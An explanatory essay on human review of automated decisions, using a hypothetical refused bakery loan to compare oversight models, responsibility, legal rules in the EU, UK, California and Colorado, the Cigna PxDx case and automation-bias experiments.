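# Human Review of Automated Decisions and the Difficulty of Tracing Harm to Those Responsible

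## What does it mean to put a human in the loop?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely shapes, about a particular person, such as whether a bank lends to her, an employer interviews her, or a welfare office stops her payments. Hospitals use such software to sort patients, and armed forces use it to identify targets. Some of it uses machine learning to derive rules from past data, and some follows rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices privacy in EU institutions, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

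Because this software makes mistakes, laws and company policies often call for a "human in the loop", a person who checks or signs off the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields, in which the human has different roles. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm, as a pilot is. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises the action, as an officer might. In machine learning, the human provides answers that help to train the model, for example by labelling pictures.

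The idea of the loop comes from engineering. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go back to early diagrams of remotely supervised machines, in which sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the motors, and the motors change what the sensors pick up. A person in that loop controls the machine. In an office, keeping a colleague in the loop means copying her into emails without expecting her to act on them. Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase confuses control with being informed, and that it makes systems look safer than anyone has shown them to be. They also find that most decision systems have no loop, because information comes in from many places and a decision goes out without feeding back into the system.

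### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a baker applies to a mid-sized lender for 15,000 euros to replace an oven. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the scoring software. It bought the software from the developer, the company that built it. The software uses records from a data supplier, here a credit-reference agency, which has mistakenly attached another woman's unpaid loan to the baker's file. The baker scores 571, below the lender's cut-off of 600, so the software recommends refusal.

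The recommendation goes to an employee, the reviewer. His manager has set him a target of three hundred files a day, which leaves 96 seconds a file over an eight-hour day without a break. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives roughly the same load to the human checker at its own imaginary loan company. The reviewer's screen shows the score, the word "refuse" and a reason, "recent default". The baker's bank statements, which show no trace of any such loan, are two screens further on. The "approve" button accepts the recommendation, while the "override" button asks for a written explanation. He clicks "approve" and the letter goes out overnight.

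The baker would have scored 640 if her file had listed only her own debts, so the refusal is wrong under the lender's own rules. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.

Of all these people, only the reviewer would usually count as the human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define that human as an individual "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". They call this definition misleading because other people chose the software, its training data and the question it answers long before the reviewer was involved. They keep it because lawmakers tend to think of the human in the loop this way. The definition also covers a reviewer who approves everything unread, since he is still involved in each decision.

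Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. No human has been in the loop since the attendants left if the task is only to move the car to the requested floor, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, nobody at the lender takes part in computing 571, but somebody takes part in refusing the loan.

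### In, on and over the loop

A human is in the loop when a decision takes effect only after a person has made or approved it, as at the lender. A human is on the loop when the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. This would be the case if the lender's refusals went out automatically at midnight unless the reviewer withdrew them first. A human over the loop, as Darapaneni and colleagues describe it, sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. At the lender, this might be a credit committee that sets the cut-off and checks each month how many applicants the software turned down. The committee could notice that refusals had doubled, but it would not notice an individual case such as the baker's.

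The prepositions in "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to what a person can do. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes classifying the person's role by its causal effect instead. The test is whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the role is constitutive, which the paper compares to a gate and calls "in the loop." If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the role is corrective, which the paper compares to a switch and calls "on the loop."

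The lender's reviewer is a gate, even if he approves files mechanically, because the files pile up when he is off sick and nobody covers for him. Under the midnight arrangement he would be a switch. In the first arrangement the computer acts only if the human approves, and in the second it acts unless the human vetoes in time. An influential scale of automation levels puts the two on neighbouring rungs, as though the second were just a bit more automatic. Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind between those rungs. An idle reviewer delays every refusal under the first arrangement but lets every refusal through under the second.

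People can also make corrections at different times. A reviewer who pulls the baker's letter before midnight changes her result, as would one who had a week to check a batch before its release. An auditor who reads the files after the letters have gone out can only change how the system treats later applicants. A committee can set limits in advance on what the software may do, without reviewing individual files. Over-the-loop work consists mostly of auditing and setting limits.

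Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has prepared and positioned to watch the process and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it does not meet this definition, even though no file can proceed without him. The lender could ask a reviewer both to decide files and to watch for faults in the software. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles but see a conflict, because he would be supervising a process he is part of.

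One answer is to extend oversight beyond the review of single decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. The real-time layer corrects single outputs. The systemic layer follows the system's behaviour over many cases and has it redesigned or retrained. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. The baker's reviewer belongs to the real-time layer. An analyst in the systemic layer might be the first to see that the credit agency keeps mixing up people with the same name.

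What the person can contribute to the decision also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) uses an idea from the theory of computation to model the human as a function that the machine can call. Here *x* is the application, *t(x)* is what the software produces from it, and *f* is the human's response to whatever the software presents.

- In "trivial monitoring" the output is *t(x)*, or nothing at all if the person halts the process.
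- In an "endpoint action" the output is *f(t(x))*: the software prepares the case and the person supplies the answer.
- In an "involved interaction" the machine consults the person repeatedly, and what it computes next depends on the replies.

Their example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver from the start.

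The baker's reviewer has an override button, so his answer can change the result. Suppose instead that his second button only put the file on hold. He could then block a refusal but never grant a loan. Chiodo and colleagues would class this as trivial monitoring, a form of being on the loop. Baum and Laux, who treat any mandatory sign-off as a gate, would put him in the loop. Neither description is false, which should worry anyone who relies on the label. The lender could truthfully tell the baker that a human approves every refusal, even though that human could not have granted her the loan.

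### What the check is for

To judge whether the reviewer is useful, we need to know what the lender wants him for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play and stress that several have nothing to do with accuracy. A person may be there to slow the process down, to preserve a job, or simply to show that something has been done. Arguments for human review rely mostly on four purposes.

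The plainest is catching errors. A reviewer who opened the baker's bank statements would have had reason to doubt that the default was hers.

Reviewers use discretion to handle a different problem, an output that is sound in general but wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. The estimate does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a physician who knows the patient can adjust it. At the lender, the equivalent might be an applicant whose takings collapsed for four months because of roadworks outside the shop. But the more freely reviewers depart from the score, the less consistently the lender treats similar applicants, and reviewers can introduce mistakes of their own.

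A third purpose is to respect the affected person. Some people hold that letting a machine decide a serious matter treats a person as an object. In the strong version of this view, having a human decide is enough to restore respect, which is hard to believe in the baker's case because she never learns that the reviewer exists. In a weaker version, respect depends on what the reviewer does, such as listening to her account, giving reasons or letting her contest the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) is closer to the weaker version. Its central question is whether the person under judgement "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision, and a reviewer's good judgement does not by itself provide that room.

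Finally, an organisation may want someone to answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate where the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. They add that the human is sometimes there as a scapegoat. The EDPS likewise warns against adding a human to deflect accountability. It also points out that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated.

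An arrangement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. The click at the lender put a name in the log, but it caught no error, involved no discretion, and gave the baker no hearing. If a statistician instead checked every refusal against the applicant's bank statements before the letters went out, the lender could catch mixed-up files like hers, but applicants would still have nobody to talk to. The lender could also open a telephone line where a patient employee explained each refusal and heard people out but had no power to change anything. The baker would then get courtesy and reasons, but not the loan, and if the lender advertised the line as a review, it would be deceiving applicants.

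### Who is responsible, and in what sense

The parties to the baker's refusal are responsible in different senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification of responsibility by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues count something as *a* cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The mixed-up record, the cut-off of 600 and the reviewer's click all belong to such a set. The score would have been 640 without the stray default, and no letter would have gone out without the click. The credit agency, the lender and the reviewer therefore all helped to cause the refusal, but this does not yet mean that any of them deserves blame.

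Moral responsibility also requires that the person could practically have acted otherwise and that the consequences were foreseeable. For blame, Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a duty or of the care that others may expect. The reviewer had an override button and knew that refusals hurt people, so he is not free of responsibility. But he had only 96 seconds, and nothing on the screen indicated that the default belonged to someone else. Porter and colleagues expect responsibility in such cases to be a matter of degree.

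They also look at a role's duties, which should be achievable and not conflict with the person's other tasks. If the manager told the reviewer to examine every file properly and also to clear three hundred a day, the job was defective, and the reviewer did not design it.

Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for it, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for a harm it did not help to cause. The usual example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong. Conversely, a party that plainly helped to cause a loss may owe nothing because no legal rule gives the victim a claim.

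The software can be a cause of the refusal, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. Ordinary intuition seems to be similar. In the experiments of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), people shifted responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team, even when they were that human.

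Different people may also answer for different parts of one event. Darapaneni and colleagues split the path to a result into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the baker's case, someone answers for the accuracy of the 571 and someone for the grounds on which the software recommended refusal. The decision was the click, which may have been a judgement or a reflex. The execution was the letter, which the lender needed the authority to send, and the lender should know whether it can take the letter back.

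Theסentence "the lender refused her" names an organisation as the one that acted, and philosophers disagree about whether this is more than shorthand for what individuals did. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes two classic positions. French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisation chart and rules for deciding, which turns individuals' acts and intentions into a corporate decision. Lewis, writing shortly after the Second World War, argued that only individuals act and answer for their actions.

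At the lender, one team chose the software, a committee fixed the cut-off and a manager set the target, and none of them had heard of the baker. If French is right, the refusal came from that structure and the lender itself can bear the blame. If Lewis is right, any blame must be divided among those people according to what each of them did, and there may be little to divide where each did something small and defensible. Porter and colleagues take a position between these two. They treat institutions as moral agents but hold that this agency ultimately reduces to that of the members, and they suggest starting with the institution when nobody can yet say which individual acted. The question is easier in law, because the lender is a legal person and the baker can direct a claim at it without knowing the reviewer's name.

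## When does the law require a human, and what counts as real review?

The baker's lender may have had no legal duty to have a person look at her file. Few laws require a company to have a human approve each decision. More often, they attach extra duties to decisions that software makes alone, so a company can either meet those duties or show that a person took part. Other laws give the applicant a right to human review afterwards if she asks for it, and some require the company to train and equip someone to monitor the system. Under any of these laws, a regulator or judge may have to decide whether a click like the reviewer's counts as real review.

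### The European right

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article covers rule-based software as well as AI.

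The article is worded as a right but works as a ban with exceptions, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. A company may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

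A lender that could rely on the contract exception might therefore let software refuse the baker with nobody watching, as long as a human was available when she complained. If the lender's staff really did decide, it would owe her none of these safeguards, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the rule, under which a single click would be enough to escape it. They want the human's part to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In their view, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. On this reading, the lender's refusal is solely automated because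 the reviewer never opened the bank statements, even though he had the authority to change the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and they give no figure for how long a reviewer should take or how often he should disagree.

### When the score is already the decision

The EU's highest court approached the problem differently in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-reference agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied the score and the bank chose how to use it.

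In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case. It also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave the woman without an explanation. The agency would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

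The ruling treats the decision as made before any human has touched the file, and a bank employee who signs the refusal afterwards does not change that. But the court did not define "strongly". The ruling plainly covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is much less clear whether it covers one whose staff weigh the score against income and savings and reach a different answer in a third of cases.

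In the baker's case, the credit agency supplied a record, and the lender's own software turned it into a score of 571, so the ruling does not make the agency the decision-maker. A court could still apply the same reasoning to the lender's score, and would then want to know how often reviewers depart from that score. If the reviewer accepts 299 of his 300 recommendations every day, the lender will struggle to argue that he is the one making the decisions.

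### The drivers in Amsterdam

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a review by Uber employees counted as real human review. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, after its software flagged suspicious patterns. The drivers argued that the software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that employees on a specialist team had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this.

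The appeal court, however, looked for evidence of what the employees had actually contributed, found too little, and concluded that their part was not much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. In a companion judgment against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied the article to scores that Ola kept on its drivers, including a fraud probability score.

The Uber judgment matters most for how it treats the burden of proof. The court expected Uber to show that its reviewers had exercised judgment. The drivers could hardly have shown the opposite, since they could not observe the reviewers' work. Placing the burden on the employer is sensible because it writes the reviewers' instructions and keeps the records of their work. However, the drivers still had to go to court, and lose once, before anyone tested Uber's account of its own procedures.

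In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. It wanted to rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change from its compromise text of February 2026.

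### Britain's version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work.

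The British statute now includes the word "meaningful", which EU regulators had to supply in guidelines. But Parliament also relaxed the rule, so companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions, and the old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data. In return, companies must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender could drop the reviewer and still comply, as long as it offered the baker those safeguards.

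The statute does not define "meaningful", which leaves much to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator. The ICO issued draft guidance on automated decisions in 2026. After working with a small group of 30 employers on their hiring practices, it concluded that many of them probably rely on solely automated decisions. These employers had recruiters on staff, but that evidently did not settle whether any recruiter took part in rejecting a given candidate.

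### Equipping the overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including software for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. This requirement applies whether or not a decision is solely automated, so having a human sign off each output does not remove it. The Act is narrower than the GDPR in that it covers only AI. It would probably not apply if the lender's score came from a simple table of points that its credit officers had written by hand.

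Article 14 is a duty on the developer, who must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
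- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of these concern what the overseer can do. The lender's override button meets one item on the list. A screen that shows "recent default" and puts the bank statements two clicks away does less to help the overseer interpret the output correctly, and the developer would be responsible for that. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their face or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

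Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A manager who sets a target of three hundred files a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each, has arguably withheld that support, even if the reviewer is well trained and free to disagree. But the article does not set a minimum time or oblige the overseer to examine any particular file. The lender could comply by assigning a skilled analyst who watches the overall pattern of refusals and never sees the baker's file.

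None of this is in force yet for such systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also postponed the Act's duties to keep logs to the same dates.

The AI Act excludes military systems, but the main American policy on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department updated in 2023, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop or forbid weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Most such weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The appropriate level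 of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting, so a commander's decision to activate a system in a defined area may be enough. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, being involved in a decision is a weaker requirement than approving it, and an officer with as little time as the lender's reviewer would count as involved.

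### California and Colorado

Two American states will begin applying new rules on 1 January 2027. Both sets of rules concern decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs, education and health care. Both also describe the human reviewer in more detail than the GDPR does, but they use the description for different purposes.

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California regulates only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Without such review, the business must give notice before using the software and explain on request how it used the affected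 person's data. In general, it must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue of about 28 million dollars or more, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

Colorado's law has no such size limit, and it can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. An employer whose recruiters make every hiring decision themselves can still come under the law if a ranking determines which applications they read first and which they never reach.

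When a covered decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then have factual errors in her data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The act adds four conditions:

- The reviewer considers the primary evidence that is relevant and available.
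- The reviewer has had training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The developer need not reveal source code or other trade secrets.

This definition is the most demanding of those compared here because part of it concerns what the reviewer does with the file. At the lender, the primary evidence would be the bank statements. However, the deployer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only if the person asks for it.

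Enforcement is also limited. According to the act's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act. It gives individuals no new right to sue, though it does settle how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

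### Who has to prove that the human mattered?

The phrase "materially influence" left an obvious loophole, because a lender could say that its reviewer had looked at the score, formed his own opinion and happened to agree. The attorney general's office, which had to write rules under the act, proposed to address this with a presumption, an assumption that stands until the company produces evidence against it. The August 2026 draft contained two versions. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, noted that they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be for a company to rebut, and judged the second easier.

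The office chose the second option. Its interim draft of October would presume influence whenever an output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same answer as the software on independent grounds, and this would happen more often as the software improved. Crenshaw added that companies would have less reason to pay for human review if it did not exempt them from the law.

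This point has some merit, because agreement with an accurate system proves very little about how a reviewer works. But a presumption only determines who must bring evidence, and the company has that evidence. Among other things, the interim draft let companies point to an independent review of substantial information, or to a hard cut-off that they had applied consistently. The baker's lender might try the second option, since it refuses everyone below 600, but the number it compares with 600 is itself the software's output.

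Crenshaw also asked the state to exclude tools that only apply thresholds or "if-then" rules set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. This would exempt much ordinary software, which can do just as much damage when its rules are badly written or when it reads someone else's record, as happened with the baker.

The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations made the opposite complaint in October 2026. They welcomed the rules as a step forward but warned that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

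The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted presumption. It applies to a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". Staney tells employers that if the recruiter saw the score, the state assumes it mattered. To rebut this, a company needs evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time he had and whether he had the authority to disagree. The baker's lender could show authority, but its records would count against it on the other two points.

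### What a second look would involve

The August draft also described the review a person can request after a refusal. The office has since replaced that draft, so its details are not law, but it is one of the few attempts by a regulator to set out step by step what a reviewer should do. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require, where feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Senior managers would not be allowed to steer the outcome, the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation, and no automated decision tool could assist. The company would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to give reasons specific to the person's evidence.

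The draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, so the reviewer first had to work out what might have gone wrong. In one example, a landlord declined to renew a tenant's lease. The software had counted violations of her rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. Running it again without that information would achieve nothing, so the reviewer had to read her evidence. Because the case concerned housing, the draft presumed that such a review was commercially reasonable unless the landlord could prove otherwise.

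In a contrasting example from the draft, a shop's software turns a customer down for a store card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft did not require the reviewer to look at the underlying evidence.

The baker's case could follow either example. If she only asked for a review, a reviewer who followed the store-card example would find that the software had worked as designed and that her score of 571 was below the cut-off of 600, so he would confirm the refusal. If she saw the words "recent default", realised that the loan was not hers and said so, the lender would have to correct the record and repeat the decision, and she would score 640. The same right to review would lead to opposite results, depending on whether she had already found the mistake herself.

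Crenshaw objected that the October version of these reviewer rules was still too prescriptive, because the statute requires "only" a trained individual with authority to override. But the enacted text also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, the two conditions the lender's reviewer fails.

The table is based on the assumptions that the lender operated in each place, every law was already in force, and no special exemption for lenders applied.

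| Rule | How the reviewer's click fares | What the baker gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably a token gesture, so the refusal is solely automated | The refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. Under the contract or consent exception she can obtain human intervention and contest the result |
| UK, Article 22A | Probably no meaningful involvement | The refusal is allowed, but she must receive information, a chance to comment, human intervention on request and a way to contest it |
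| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The click itself decides little. The screen design and the 96 seconds may breach the duties of developer and lender | No review of her own file under these two articles |
| California, "human involvement" | Fails, because he did not analyse other relevant information | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado, "materially influence" | The state presumes that the score influenced him, and the lender has little to rebut it with | An explanation within thirty days, correction of wrong data and a right to request review |
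| Colorado, "meaningful human review" | Fails, because he ignored the primary evidence and defaulted to the output | A fresh review if she asks, where commercially reasonable |

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

In nearly every jurisdiction, merely clicking to approve a decision does not legally count as human review, but somebody has to find out that this is all the reviewer did. A "solely automated" threshold also gives companies a reason to create reviewers who are hard to tell from real ones. The duties apply in full if no human takes part and not at all if one does, so a company that wants to avoid them will look for the cheapest human who appears to pass the test.

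Quick review saves the lender a lot of labor. If reading a loan file properly takes fifteen minutes, a reviewer could finish 32 a day, and the lender would need more than nine people to do what one now does at 96 seconds a file. The refusal letter would look the same either way. Unless the baker sues or a regulator visits, the lender's statement that a human approved the decision is likely to go unchallenged.

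She would then be worse off than if the lender had employed no reviewer, because an openly automated refusal would give her the right to reach a human and contest the result. With a reviewer, the lender can tell her that a human has already decided and that she has no such right. Tests such as California's reduce the problem by describing what the reviewer must do, but the business is still the first to judge whether it meets the test. Colorado's presumption goes further, because a company that relies on its reviewer must be able to produce evidence about him.

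The best-known example comes from American health insurance, where the relevant rules required a doctor's judgement and did not depend on the word "solely". In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. Claims that did not match went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign off the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about a hundred hours in total.

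Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said that no patient was denied treatment, because the check came afterwards. Some of this is fair, since the average does not show how many refusals were wrong, and checking a diagnosis against a list may need little medical thought. But a patient whose claim is refused after a test is left with the bill. And if the check needed no judgement, the doctor's signature seems to have served only to meet a requirement that a doctor decide.

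Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

ProPublica also found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If other companies' customers appeal at the same rate, a right to human review on request, such as Colorado's, will leave about 95 percent of refusals as the software made them.

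## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A reviewer who reads every file can still add more errors than he removes, because he can change correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Whether he helps depends on his catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that he corrects, and his wrongful override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that he changes to wrong ones.

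### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose the baker's lender handles 10,000 applications and its software gets 400 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors leaves 240. If he also wrongly overrides 1 percent of the 9,600 correct outputs, he adds 96 new errors, for a total of 336, which is 64 fewer than with no reviewer. A colleague who makes wrongful overrides at the same rate but catches only 15 percent of the errors leaves 340 and adds 96, for a total of 436, which is 36 more than with no reviewer.

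The break-even point is where corrections equal new errors. Here that means 96 catches out of 400, a catch rate of 24 percent. More generally, let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

and this is lower than *e* only if

*c* > *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

Dividing both sides by *w* makes the condition easier to picture. The lender's software is right 24 times for every time it is wrong, so a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they are more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. A reviewer who overrides files at random therefore adds errors, while one who approves everything leaves all 400 in place.

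As software improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than he introduces. If the software made 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who wrongly changed 1 percent of the correct outputs would have to catch 99 of the errors to break even. If it made 50, he would introduce more errors than he corrected even if he caught them all.

Counting errors this way treats them as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a wrong refusal left standing does five times as much harm as a wrongful override, the break-even catch rate at the lender falls from 24 percent to just under 5. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a mediocre reviewer, but it still requires estimates of both rates. The lender's log provides neither, because it records how often the reviewer overrides the software but not whether he was right to do so.

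### Experiments with wrong advice

Most measurements come from experiments that show people a mixture of right and wrong advice and record who corrects the errors. Much of this work is in medicine, where surgery, a biopsy or a later scan can confirm the right answer. A lender, by contrast, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

In a well-known 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8 percent of the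 time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 test images, or 70 percent. At the rates above, the inexperienced readers would have rated about 62 percent of the images correctly, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced readers would have rated about 71 percent correctly.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these figures to hospitals. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, their error rate was far higher than that of products in use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

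Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial AI product and cameras that tracked where readers looked. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with the AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. They also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images when using the AI.

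False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot when working alone but only two did with the AI. Readers may handle false alarms better because they can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but have nothing to inspect when the AI fails to mark something. The study is small, and everyone did the unaided round first, so the order may explain some of the change.

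Reviewers did much better in a randomised crossover experiment on knee injuries. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2 percent alone and 96.4 percent with the AI, which was also higher than the AI's own accuracy of about 91 percent. In 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after it gave wrong advice. These cases, which the researchers attributed to automation bias, made up 45.5 percent of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI.

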